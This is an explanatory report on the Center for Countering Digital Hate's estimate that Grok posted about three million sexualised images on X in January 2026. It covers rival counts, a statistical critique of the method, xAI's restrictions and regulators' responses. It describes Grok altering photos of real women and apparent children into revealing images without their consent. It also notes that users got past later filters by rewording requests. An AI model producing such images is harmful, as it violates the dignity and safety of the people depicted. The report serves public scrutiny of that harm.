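# The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate that Grok generated three million sexualised images, January 2026

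## How Grok came to post sexualised images of real people, May 2025 to 8 January 2026

On 22 January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British-American non-profit that studies online hate and campaigns against it, estimated that the chatbot Grok had posted about three million sexualised images on the social network X in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Many were made from ordinary photographs of real people, most often women, which strangers had asked Grok to alter.

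xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, makes Grok, and in January 2026 it also owned X, the former Twitter. (SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has since absorbed xAI, and later sources call the AI business SpaceXAI.) People can use Grok on its own website and app, where they can generate pictures in private. On X, Grok has an account that replies in public to posts that mention it. xAI added image generation in August 2024. The CCDH's estimate covers only what the public account on X posted, and so do the earlier counts described below.

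### How a request worked

A user replied to someone else's photograph on X, mentioned Grok's account and described in ordinary words how the person should be dressed. Grok generated an altered version and posted it in the same thread. The person in the photograph, their followers and anyone else who viewed the thread could see both the request and the altered picture.

In late December X added an "edit image" button, and many complaints followed, as Fatimah reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026). The button put the same function one click away from any picture on the site. Users could alter other people's images and videos without the original poster's permission or knowledge, as Harrison Dupré noted in *Live Coverage* (2026), a running timeline of the affair. Simple, direct requests were enough, and users needed no technical trick to get past a safeguard,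 according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms.

People mostly called on Grok in other people's threads. In *Grok Unleashed*, the same group's first report on the subject, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person calling on Grok was not the author of the original post. At least a quarter of the mentions were requests for images, but the percentages cover every use of Grok, including plain questions, so they do not give the share of edits that the subject had not wanted.

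Reuters, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026), described one such thread from the viewpoint of the woman pictured. A musician in Rio de Janeiro posted a photograph of herself just before midnight on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw from her notifications that users were asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini. She assumed the chatbot would refuse, but it complied. When she protested on X, copycats asked for more explicit versions.

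Nudification tools, or "nudifiers", which alter a photo so that the person in it appears undressed, had existed for years. Reuters noted that before Grok they had mostly stayed on niche websites and Telegram channels, and usually took some effort or a payment to use. Grok was free and available to millions of X users, as TechSpot pointed out. Probably the larger difference was that Grok's account posted the picture under the woman's own post, whereas she might never see one made with a private tool. Even one habitual maker of such fakes complained, according to Indicator, a publication on digital deception, that the requests under girls' posts would ruin things for everyone and belonged in private groups.

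*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), compared Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for fake sexual imagery of real people. At its peak in 2023, the forum hosted 43,000 videos depicting 3,800 people. In early January, Grok produced more images of all kinds on an average day than the forum had videos at its peak. The comparison is loose, because the forum hosted sexual videos, while Grok produced still pictures, many of them of people in swimwear.

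Because Grok posted its pictures publicly, outsiders could collect and count them, which they cannot do with the output of a private app.

### From the first reports to the surge

Reports that Grok would swap women's clothes for bikinis or lingerie began to appear in May 2025. In August xAI introduced a "spicy mode" that let users of Grok's website generate adult content. The mode was part of Grok Imagine, an image and video generator. *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) traced the problem to Grok Imagine's launch. Civil society and child safety groups wrote to xAI at the time to warn of a flood of nonconsensual deepfakes. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a watchdog group that signed the letter, told Reuters that the groups had called the image generator "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized".

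The December wave of requests built up over about two weeks. The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X and found the first recent successful request on 17 December, a rise on the 27th and hundreds of requests by the 30th. The search could find only posts that were still online, so the trend may have started earlier. The launch of the editing button is usually dated to 29 December, the first day of the CCDH's count, but Harrison Dupré reports that Musk announced the feature on the 24th.

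On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Conger and colleagues obtained image counts for Grok's account from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million, roughly fourteen times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. These totals include all images, sexualised or not.

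Conger and colleagues date the surge in interest to Musk's posts. The timing fits that explanation, but it fits others nearly as well. The editing button was new, requests were already rising, and publicity about the trend was driving more of it. Indicator, citing CNN, adds that the abuse followed a meeting at which Musk had expressed frustration with the restrictions on Grok's image and video generation. It is unclear whether anyone at xAI then loosened a filter; Chan wrote only that late in December Grok "apparently began granting" a large number of such requests. Daily totals are not enough to separate these causes. The number of images fell sharply after 8 January, when X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users.

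### The first counts

Several outsiders tried to measure the surge while it was going on, and each caught a different slice of it.

Bouchaud had the largest sample. On 2 January he gathered 20,000 images that Grok's account had posted between 25 December and 1 January at the request of about 8,500 users, without filtering them by content. He had Gemini, Google's AI model, label each image. Gemini labelled 53% of the images as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got the same proportions.

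The model also classified 2% of the images, or about 400, as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. AI Forensics later pointed out that the people in this group were not necessarily in minimal attire. Bouchaud went through the group by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample.

The study could not provide a total. Bouchaud described the collection as not exhaustive, and only its last two days fall within the surge. The study also measured how people in the pictures were dressed, not whether they had consented. Indicator observed that adult performers had begun asking Grok to undress them in their own photographs to benefit from the attention the trend was getting, and a count based on clothing includes those pictures.

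Reuters reporters reviewed ten minutes of public requests to Grok at midday, US Eastern Time, on Friday 2 January, and found 102 attempts to have it put people in bikinis. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more, a little over a quarter of the attempts. Most of the requests had disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so a count that relies on posts collected days later may miss some. Reuters said it could not determine the full scale, and ten minutes of one day are too little to extrapolate from.

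Peryton Intelligence, a firm that analyses online hate, counted 199,612 requests over the whole of the same day. The rate Reuters observed would have produced about 14,700 requests in 24 hours, a fourteenth of Peryton's figure. The time of day probably does not explain the gap, because midday in New York is not a quiet hour on X. More likely, the reporters' search found only some of the requests, or the two teams defined a request differently. Peryton's figure measures demand and does not show how many requests produced an image.

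Genevieve Oh, who researches social media and deepfakes, counted the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. She found about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). (Indicator mistakenly reported this as 6,700 in a day.) Oh's rate works out at about 160,000 images a day. If it had held from 31 December to 8 January, the total would have been around 1.4 million, but one day's count is not enough reason to assume that it did.

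Grok was posting an average of 20,000 images of all kinds each hour in that period. Oh's rate is about a third of that, well below Bouchaud's 53%. The two covered different days, and Bouchaud's category, "minimal attire", is probably wider than Oh's, "sexually suggestive". The AI detection company Copyleaks reported roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, while Oh's figure is more than a hundred a minute. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative, and it covered only the stream of images the company was watching.

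By the second week of January, the available figures were a share of images with no total number, a count of requests that didn't show whether Grok had fulfilled them, and an hourly rate for a single day. The CCDH set out to combine a share with a total.

### The CCDH and its dispute with Musk

The CCDH campaigns for tighter regulation of social media platforms. When it published its estimate, it had been in open conflict with Musk for two and a half years. In July 2023 X sued the group over research that had reported a rise in hate speech after Musk bought the platform. X accused the CCDH of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, as Kolodny reported in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. The claims were largely about how the CCDH had obtained its data. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which supported the CCDH in court, X argued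 that the group had broken X's terms of service by scraping posts (collecting them automatically).

A federal judge in California dismissed the suit on 25 March 2024, writing that the "case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed, and the appeal was still pending when the CCDH published its Grok estimate. The case was about the collection of data and the right to publish criticism, so its dismissal isn't evidence that the group's figures are accurate.

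The group's founder and chief executive, Imran Ahmed, also faces action by the US government. The US District Court for the District of Columbia described the background in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026). In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials he held responsible for censoring Americans. On 5 December the European Commission fined X roughly $140 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on the duties of online platforms. An under secretary of state responded by recommending that Rubio find two permanent residents of the United States deportable. On 19 December Rubio made that finding against Ahmed, who is British, and four days later he announced entry bans on Ahmed and four other people. According to the court, the grounds in Ahmed's case were the CCDH's research on hate and disinformation and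 its campaigns to make platforms and advertisers act on it. The Grok estimate came later, so it cannot have been the reason.

Ahmed sued, and on 25 December 2025 a federal court in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining him. On 14 July 2026, in a separate case brought by a coalition of researchers, the court in the District of Columbia stayed the visa policy, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. Judge Loretta Preska dismissed Ahmed's own suit on 8 September (Singh and Raymond, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*, 2026). She wrote that he "very well may have valid causes of action", but that a recent appeal ruling left her without jurisdiction to hear them. She kept the restraining order in force for five more business days so that he could appeal, and the CCDH asked her to extend it.

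In *We will not be silenced* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate's statement on the ruling, Ahmed cited the Grok study as an example of the work the government was punishing him for. He said the group's research had "found" that Grok generated three million sexualised images, "including 23,000 depicting children". In January the CCDH had presented both numbers as estimates extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images.

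## How the CCDH arrived at three million, and what the figure measures

*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, estimates the number of sexualised images by multiplying their share of a random sample by the total number of images that Grok's account had posted. The arithmetic is sound. Most of the confusion about the result comes from what the group chose to count as sexualised and what it did not try to find out.

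### From 20,000 images to three million

The study covers the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January inclusive. Grok's account posted about 4.6 million images in that time, and the CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 of them. Some reports, including Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, end the period on 9 January, the day the CCDH says X restricted the feature to paying users.

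The total probably came from a commercial analytics service. Engadget relayed a claim that many such services have reliable data on X because they use the platform's API, the interface through which outside software requests data. Tweet Binder's counts for the New York Times also fit the total. The CCDH's results imply an unrounded total of about 4.62 million. Tweet Binder counted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, which leaves at most about 220,000 for 29 and 30 December. That is plausible because it fits within Tweet Binder's count for the nine days up to 30 December, when requests were rising. However, the CCDH and the Times may have used the same supplier, in which case a flaw in its data would affect both.

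The CCDH used an AI model for most of the sorting. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), it used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, to judge whether each image was photorealistic, whether it was sexualised and how old the people in it were. A photorealistic image counted as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, angle or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. The CCDH reports an F1 score of 95% for this step.

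The researchers manually reviewed the images that the AI-assisted process had identified as showing children, to confirm that the person shown was "clearly under the age of 18". They also took steps to avoid viewing child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

The model labelled 12,995 of the 20,000 images as sexualised, or 65%. Each image in the sample represents about 231 images overall, which gives an estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images, or about 190 a minute over eleven days. The 12,995 include 101 images of apparent children, which gives an estimate of 23,338, or one every 41 seconds. Red Hot Cyber also reports an estimate of about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children, mostly anime. These are not part of the 23,338, because the main count included only photorealistic images.

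The rates are averages over a very uneven period. If Tweet Binder's counts are right, Grok produced less than 7% of the images on 29 and 30 December. The pace was therefore far below 190 a minute on those two days and, if the sexualised share stayed the same, about 220 a minute over the following nine.

### How far off the estimate could be

Figures such as 3,002,712 are less exact than they look, because they are estimates from a sample. The last column below gives 95% confidence intervals, which show how much each estimate could vary by chance in sampling. These intervals were calculated for this report from the CCDH's counts, and the sample count for cartoons was calculated from the published total.

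| Category | Images in the sample | Estimated total | Range from sampling error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised and photorealistic, all ages | 12,995 | 3,002,712 | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Of these, apparent children | 101 | 23,338 | 19,000 to 28,000 |
| Cartoon-style images of children | about 43 | about 9,900 | 7,000 to 13,000 |

The standard error of a share *p* in a random sample of *n* items is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For a share of 65% and a sample of 20,000, it is about a third of a percentage point. The 95% range extends roughly twice that on either side, or about 31,000 images in three million. Chance matters more for the children's figure, which is based on only 101 images, because another random sample could easily have contained 85 or 115.

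The classifier's mistakes could affect the estimate more than random sampling error. Published criticism of the method has been sparse and mild, but Engadget pointed to this weakness, writing that the use of an AI tool "may warrant some degree of caution".

The F1 score limits how large the error can be without revealing its direction. It combines precision (the share of flagged images that really are sexualised) with recall (the share of sexualised images that the model flagged):

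F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score treats precision and recall alike, so a model that flags too many images can have the same score as one that flags too few. The true total equals the flagged total multiplied by precision and divided by recall. If both are 95%, the errors cancel out and the estimate stays at three million. A precision of 91% and a recall of 99% also give an F1 score of about 95%, but the true total would then be about 2.76 million. If the two values were swapped, it would be about 3.27 million.

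At the extremes, the true total would be about 2.7 million if recall were perfect, or about 3.3 million if precision were perfect. Classifier error could therefore shift the estimate about ten times as far as sampling error, though the total would still round to three million. This holds only if the classifier performed as well on the sample as it did on the images used to test it.

The F1 score that the CCDH reports measures how well the model identified sexualised images, not how well it judged age. The manual check could remove adults whom the model had mistaken for children, but it could not recover children whom the model had missed, and the word "clearly" would tend to exclude older teenagers. If the steps to avoid CSAM kept some images out of the review, the count also omits the worst ones. Reviewers could also mistake adults for children, since the age of a person in a generated image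 is a matter of judgement. On balance, the count of 101 is more likely to be too low than too high.

It is still more than three times the 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire that Bouchaud found in a sample of the same size. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but his sample came mostly from the days before the surge, and his category was narrower.

On 15 January, a week after the study period ended, 29 of the 101 images of children (29%) were still accessible on X. Scaled up like the other figures, that would be about 6,700 images, though a base of 29 makes this very rough. Engadget reported that even where a post had gone, anyone with the picture's direct web address could still open it. The finding does not show who took the other posts down. X may have removed them, or the users who had asked for the pictures may have deleted their requests and had Grok's replies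 taken down as well.

The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* contrasted the 29% figure with Musk's statement that he knew of no "naked underage images" from Grok. The figure and his statement do not conflict, because the CCDH's definition of a sexualised image includes a picture of a child in a swimsuit.

### What the study did not examine

The researchers analysed finished pictures but did not collect users' prompts or the photographs users had asked Grok to alter. As a result, the CCDH wrote, the study could not separate edits of existing photographs from images that Grok had generated from text alone. It also could not assess whether the people pictured had consented, or whether the original photograph was already sexualised.

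The estimate therefore counts all of these cases equally. A woman who posted her own beach photograph and asked Grok for a different background would add one image to the three million, as would a user who asked for a picture of an invented woman in lingerie or one who had Grok undress a classmate. The definition would exclude a sexualised cartoon of an adult, and might exclude a humiliating picture of a real, fully dressed woman.

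Including swimwear probably affects the total more than any other part of the definition. There was good reason to include it, because many users were asking for bikinis and a definition limited to nudity would have missed much of the abuse. But it makes "sexualised" far broader than "explicit". The CCDH's results table has one line for all sexualised images and one for those of children, so it does not show how many of the three million were swimwear pictures and how many were more extreme.

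Some of the images in the CCDH's sample showed real people who are very unlikely to have agreed to them. The researchers recognised public figures including Taylor Swift, Kamala Harris and Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. In one case they also identified the source picture, a schoolgirl's selfie that a user had asked Grok to alter. These examples are not enough to estimate what share of the images were nonconsensual.

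The estimate also counts images, not people. If twenty users each asked for a version of the same photograph, the woman in it would account for twenty images. Three million images could therefore show far fewer than three million people, and the sample provides no way to tell how many.

### The New York Times count

The New York Times published a lower estimate on the same day as the CCDH. Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January, about 26 times as many as the CCDH analysed. They used one AI model to pick out images containing women and another to judge whether the images were sexual. These were presumably Grounding DINO, which finds objects in a picture from a written description, and OpenAI's moderation tool, since the article links to both. Reporters then checked a selection by hand.

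The Times concluded that at least 41% of the images were sexualised images of women. Applying that share to Tweet Binder's nine-day total gives 1.8 million. The reporters analysed only the middle seven of those nine days, so the figure depends on the share being about the same on the first and last days.

The Times estimate is 1.2 million lower than the CCDH's. Applying the CCDH's 65% to the Times total of 4.4 million gives about 2.9 million, so the CCDH's two extra days explain little of the difference. The Times also counted only women, while the CCDH counted everyone. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. If the same share applies here, excluding men and boys lowers the figure to about 2.3 million.

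The remaining difference of about half a million images probably comes from how each team defined and detected sexual content. The Times called its estimate conservative, and a model built to moderate sexual content may well not flag an ordinary swimwear picture, which the CCDH's definition includes. A difference in definition may also explain why Genevieve Oh's count for 5 and 6 January, which Bloomberg Law reported, comes to only about 112 images a minute.

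The Times did not measure consent either, but its reporters observed that some of the altered pictures showed well-known influencers, musicians and actresses, and others showed people who appeared to be ordinary users of X.

### How later accounts overstated the result

An AFP report on SpaceDaily noted that the CCDH had not said how many of the images were made without consent. Other accounts assumed that all of them were. *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in the AI incident database kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, describes "around 3 million non-consensual sexualized images". An AI system wrote the entry's text, and a notice on the page warns that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

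Heise's *Analyses* called the images in both the CCDH's and the Times's counts "sexualized deepfakes", and MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) used the same phrase in its headline. "Deepfake" usually implies a fabricated picture of a real person, but the CCDH did not establish that every image showed a real person. Red Hot Cyber wrote of three million "sexually explicit" images, although the CCDH's definition includes ordinary swimwear.

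News reports changed the children's figure in similar ways. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* said the CCDH had claimed that Grok created CSAM every 41 seconds. Some of the 101 images may meet the legal definition of CSAM in some countries, but the CCDH did not apply a legal test. CyberScoop wrote that "at least 23,000" images appeared to depict children, presenting the middle of a range as its minimum. Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say*, a report on a lawsuit against xAI, gave the sample size as 200,000 images, ten times the actual number.

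Several outlets also confused the two estimates, perhaps partly because the opening sentence of the Times article credits both organisations with the figure of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* repeated this, and The Independent attributed "almost two million" images of women to the CCDH alone. Klasfeld (2026), in *Saturday Rewind*, described the Times article as based on the CCDH's research, but the Times used its own sample and models. Treating the two as one study hides the best evidence for the scale of the surge, which is that two teams sorted the images separately and both counted well over a million.

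The CCDH's public statements claimed more than its study did. A spokesperson told the South West Londoner, a local news site, that the estimate came from "a manually reviewed, representative sample", but the study describes manual review only for the images of children. In Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*, the group called Grok "an industrial-scale machine for the production of sexual abuse material". Imran Ahmed told Klasfeld that Musk had given the world "a child-porn generator". The study did not measure how much of Grok's output was legally abuse material, and its 101 images of apparent children made up about one in 130 of the sexualised images in the sample.

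## What xAI and X said and changed, January to autumn 2026

X and xAI could have checked the CCDH's estimate against their own records, because every image it covered came from an account they ran, but neither appears to have published a figure. Conger and colleagues noted that neither company responded when the New York Times asked for comment for its article on the two estimates. X came closest to discussing scale on 6 January, when its head of product, Nikita Bier, posted that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in X's history. He did not mention the images.

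Neither company is known to have challenged the estimate since. But an objection in a court filing or a letter to legislators could have gone unreported, and silence from a company facing lawsuits is poor evidence that it accepts the estimate.

### Official statements and Grok's own posts

In early January Grok's account posted about "lapses in safeguards". Grok generates its posts in response to users' messages, and a differently worded message can produce a different account of the same events. Although the post read like an admission by xAI, it is not evidence that anyone there had found a fault or was repairing one. The usable sources for the companies' position are Musk, X's spokespeople and X's safety account.

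Musk first commented on 2 January, with a laughing emoji, according to Harrison Dupré. The next day he wrote that X would treat people who had Grok produce illegal material as though they had uploaded it. An X spokesperson repeated this and added that X removes illegal material, permanently suspends the accounts responsible and works with law enforcement. Musk did not explain whether X would look for these users itself or leave that to the people in the pictures.

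Although users chose to ask for these images, xAI's model made them and its chatbot published them. The requests are therefore only weakly comparable to uploads, where the user supplies a finished picture and the platform usually holds that user responsible. The warning applied only to illegal content, and many of the swimwear pictures were probably legal in many countries, so the people who requested them had little to fear from it.

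xAI has since taken this position to court. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had used Grok to generate CSAM. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*, called the case the first of its kind and pointed out that xAI was facing other suits that argued the opposite. The company had already used its terms of service against someone who complained about the images. When Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January over fake images of her, xAI countersued and alleged that she had broken those terms.

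PBS News reported that journalists who sent the company questions at first received only the words "legacy media lies". This was an automatic reply, and reporters were still getting it in early February.

### Musk's "literally zero"

On 14 January Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", and added, "Literally zero." The CCDH's estimate, published eight days later, does not contradict him, because it included children in swimwear. News reports have often presented the two together, as The Jerusalem Post did in April.

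Better evidence against Musk's statement comes from Grok's website and app, which the CCDH did not study. AI Forensics, working with the magazine Wired, reviewed about 800 items that users had made there. Almost 10%, or about 80, appeared to show very young people in photorealistic sexual scenes. The researchers used items that were still available, not a random sample, so the share is a poor guide to Grok's output as a whole. Wired published the finding on 7 January, a week before Musk's post.

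"Zero" was very probably wrong as a description of what Grok had produced, but Musk was describing what he knew, which outsiders can't check. He may not have seen the article, and he could dispute the ages of the people depicted because they do not exist.

### The restrictions, January to March

X and xAI announced or introduced four restrictions in ten weeks, two on who could make images and two on what the images could show.

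| Date | Restriction | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 January | Only paying users can get images from Grok's account on X | Anything subscribers ask for; the "edit image" button; Grok's website and app |
| 14 January | Grok's account no longer edits pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for any user | Grok's website and app |
| 14 January | X and xAI "geoblock" images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing where the law forbids them | Every country where such images are legal |
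| By 19 March | Only paying subscribers can use Grok Imagine on the website and app | Anything subscribers ask for within xAI's content rules |

The two dates for the first restriction probably reflect time zones. The restriction cut the number of people who could use Grok's account to make images, but Harrison Dupré noted that subscribers could still have the chatbot undress people in images. Grok's replies to everyone else linked to a page where they could subscribe. Non-subscribers could also use Grok's website, which was still producing far more graphic images for free.

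The announcement of 14 January went further, and DW reported that the block on edits applied to all users of Grok's account, including paying subscribers. Image generation through the account remained limited to subscribers, according to TechSpot (2026). Geoblocking, which switches off a function for users in particular countries, was narrower because it depended on local law. Users could still generate an image of a real person in underwear if their country had no law against it.

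The worldwide block covered only edits by the Grok account on X, but some coverage made the change sound broader. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that xAI was disabling people's ability to create such images with Grok. Neither measure dealt with pictures that Grok had already posted. On 15 January, the CCDH could still open 29 of these, all showing apparent children.

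In the same announcement X claimed "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. But *Sexualized images on X*, by Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a watchdog group that studies automated systems, described a public account that promoted nudification tools. AlgorithmWatch reported one of the account's posts, and X replied that the post did not violate its policies. In June 2025 the group had asked X for data to help it detect such tools, as the DSA allows researchers to do. X refused, saying the group had not shown a link to the risks the law covers.

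### Whether the restrictions worked on X

The best measurement of the change comes from AI Forensics' second report, published on 20 January. The share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half in the group's first sample to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. That is a drop of more than four-fifths in the share, and the number of such images must have fallen further, because Grok was also posting far fewer images by then.

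AI Forensics concluded that X had put some safeguards in place, but it is less clear which ones caused the decline. The decline had begun before X announced the block on edits on 14 January. That was the last day of the new sample, so most of the sampled images probably date from before the announcement. xAI may have quietly tightened its filters a few days earlier. The limit to paying users may also have changed the mix of requests, since people who had joined in for a joke were less likely to pay.

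The block was partial. Conger and colleagues observed that by 22 January Grok was ignoring most requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In early February, Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reported that the safeguards stopped obvious requests but that users could get around them with different wording. X had promised to protect "real people", so the results for men suggest that xAI had built or tested the filter mainly on pictures of women.

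These press tests show that the filter could fail, but not how often it did, because reporters looking for a gap try many requests and write about the ones that succeed. The AI Forensics figures are a better guide to volume, and they suggest a large improvement on X within two weeks of the peak.

### Grok's website and app

The restrictions achieved much less outside X. On 15 January, the day after the announcement, reporters from Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge found that Grok's separate website and app still generated photorealistic nude images of real people, including for users in the UK. AI Forensics also found that these services would depict full nudity and sexual acts, well beyond what Grok's account posted on X. On 19 January the group was still finding Grok Imagine pictures and videos of people it suspected were minors. It passed them to French regulators and to Point de Contact,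 a French organisation. Under the DSA, platforms must give priority to Point de Contact's reports of illegal content.

Outsiders cannot count what people make in private, so a user who moved from X to the app would disappear from every public measurement. Some of the fall in January may therefore be a shift to places where researchers could not see the images, but the available evidence does not show how much.

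By 19 March xAI had limited Grok Imagine to paid subscribers. The rules for subscribers remained permissive. Musk said that month that "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine", according to PC Gamer. R-rated films, which under-17s in the US may see only with an adult, can include nudity and sex scenes. Applied to generated images, this standard doesn't address whether the people shown consented, because film actors have already agreed to appear.

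In June Wired looked at images and videos that users had made public on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that Wired had found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an American elected official still accessible that week. Guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating openly. xAI removed the links that Wired had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

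xAI took down the dozens of items only after journalists pointed them out. The items showed famous people and were on public pages of xAI's own site, which should make them among the easiest for the company to find. They were far fewer than the millions posted in January, and some may have been older than the restrictions.

### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026 and took on its legal problems shortly before selling shares to the public. On 1 June, SpaceX filed an amended prospectus, *S-1/A* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The company named Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode in it as sources of "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It also told investors that investigations in several countries could lead to penalties or to losing access to some markets, which it said had happened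 before. It may have meant the countries that temporarily blocked Grok in January or earlier action against X.

In January Musk had put the responsibility on users, but SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that features it had designed made such images more likely. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, and SpaceX cautioned that by mentioning a past event it was not stating that the event had occurred.

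In the prospectus, SpaceX also reported setting aside $399 million as of 31 March for legal losses it considered probable and could estimate. Several accounts have misread this figure, which covers litigation across the whole group. The group's other disputes include patent claims and a lawsuit over the gas turbines at one of its data centres. SpaceX did not say how much of the money, if any, was for cases about Grok's images, which it intended to fight "vigorously".

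Clubic nevertheless reported that SpaceX had put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), another AI-written entry in its incident database, gives "over $500 million", about the same amount. Both may have used the accounts for an earlier date. The entry also says SpaceX disclosed that nonconsensual images had been made, some involving minors, but the company's June prospectus described these as allegations.

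The legal risk grew in November, when two Democratic attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

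## How regulators, legislators and courts responded, January to December 2026

Governments on three continents had been dealing with Grok's images for ten months when the two attorneys general sued in November. Several of those governments had acted before the CCDH published its estimate.

| Date in 2026 | Action |
|---|---|
| 2 January | French ministers report Grok's images to prosecutors |
| 10 and 11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, block Grok |
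| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opens an investigation into X |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation into xAI |
| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok |
| 22 January | The CCDH publishes its estimate |
| 23 January | 35 US state attorneys general call on xAI to stop Grok making sexual deepfakes |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation into X |
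| 3 February | Britain's data protection regulator opens investigations into X and xAI; French police search X's Paris offices |

The estimate came too late to influence the blocks or the first investigations. Ofcom's page on the case, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), gives "widespread reports" about Grok as the reason for investigating. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) attributes one of these reports to the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet. Ofcom does not cite the CCDH on the case page, last updated in October, or in its February statement on the investigation.

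The attorneys general wrote one day after the estimate appeared, and the Commission acted four days after it appeared. The estimate could have influenced both, but the dates do not show that it did. The New York Times published its own count on the same day as the CCDH, and Ireland's media regulator had been consulting the Commission about Grok since at least 6 January.

The estimate appears in later argument about the cases. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) states that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images and links to the CCDH's study as the source. The CCDH's figure was an estimate, and the group had not applied a legal test for CSAM.

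### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom is investigating X under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms with users in Britain to assess the risk that those users will come across illegal content. Platforms must also take proportionate steps to keep the most serious kinds, including intimate image abuse and CSAM, from reaching them, and must remove such material swiftly once they know about it.

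The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explained that a platform must also update its risk assessment before it changes its service. This could be the hardest duty for X to show it met, because the surge came within days of X adding the "edit image" button in late December. Ofcom can use X's own records to determine whether it assessed the button beforehand, without knowing how many images Grok made.

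If X broke the law, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases of continuing failure to comply, it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and was not satisfied with the first reply, according to *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. It opened a formal case a week later. In February and March it planned a "behavioural audit", in which its researchers would examine X and Grok using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

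The case covers Grok's account on X but mostly leaves out Grok's standalone website and app. The Act applies to content that users share with each other, to search results and to pornography. When a chatbot makes a picture for one person without searching the internet, the Act generally applies only if the picture is pornographic, and then the main requirement is to check users' ages. Ofcom (2026) said on 3 February that it therefore could not investigate the standalone service's creation of illegal images, though it was still considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks. The main British case does not cover the most graphic pictures that AI Forensics and Wired found, which came from the website and app.

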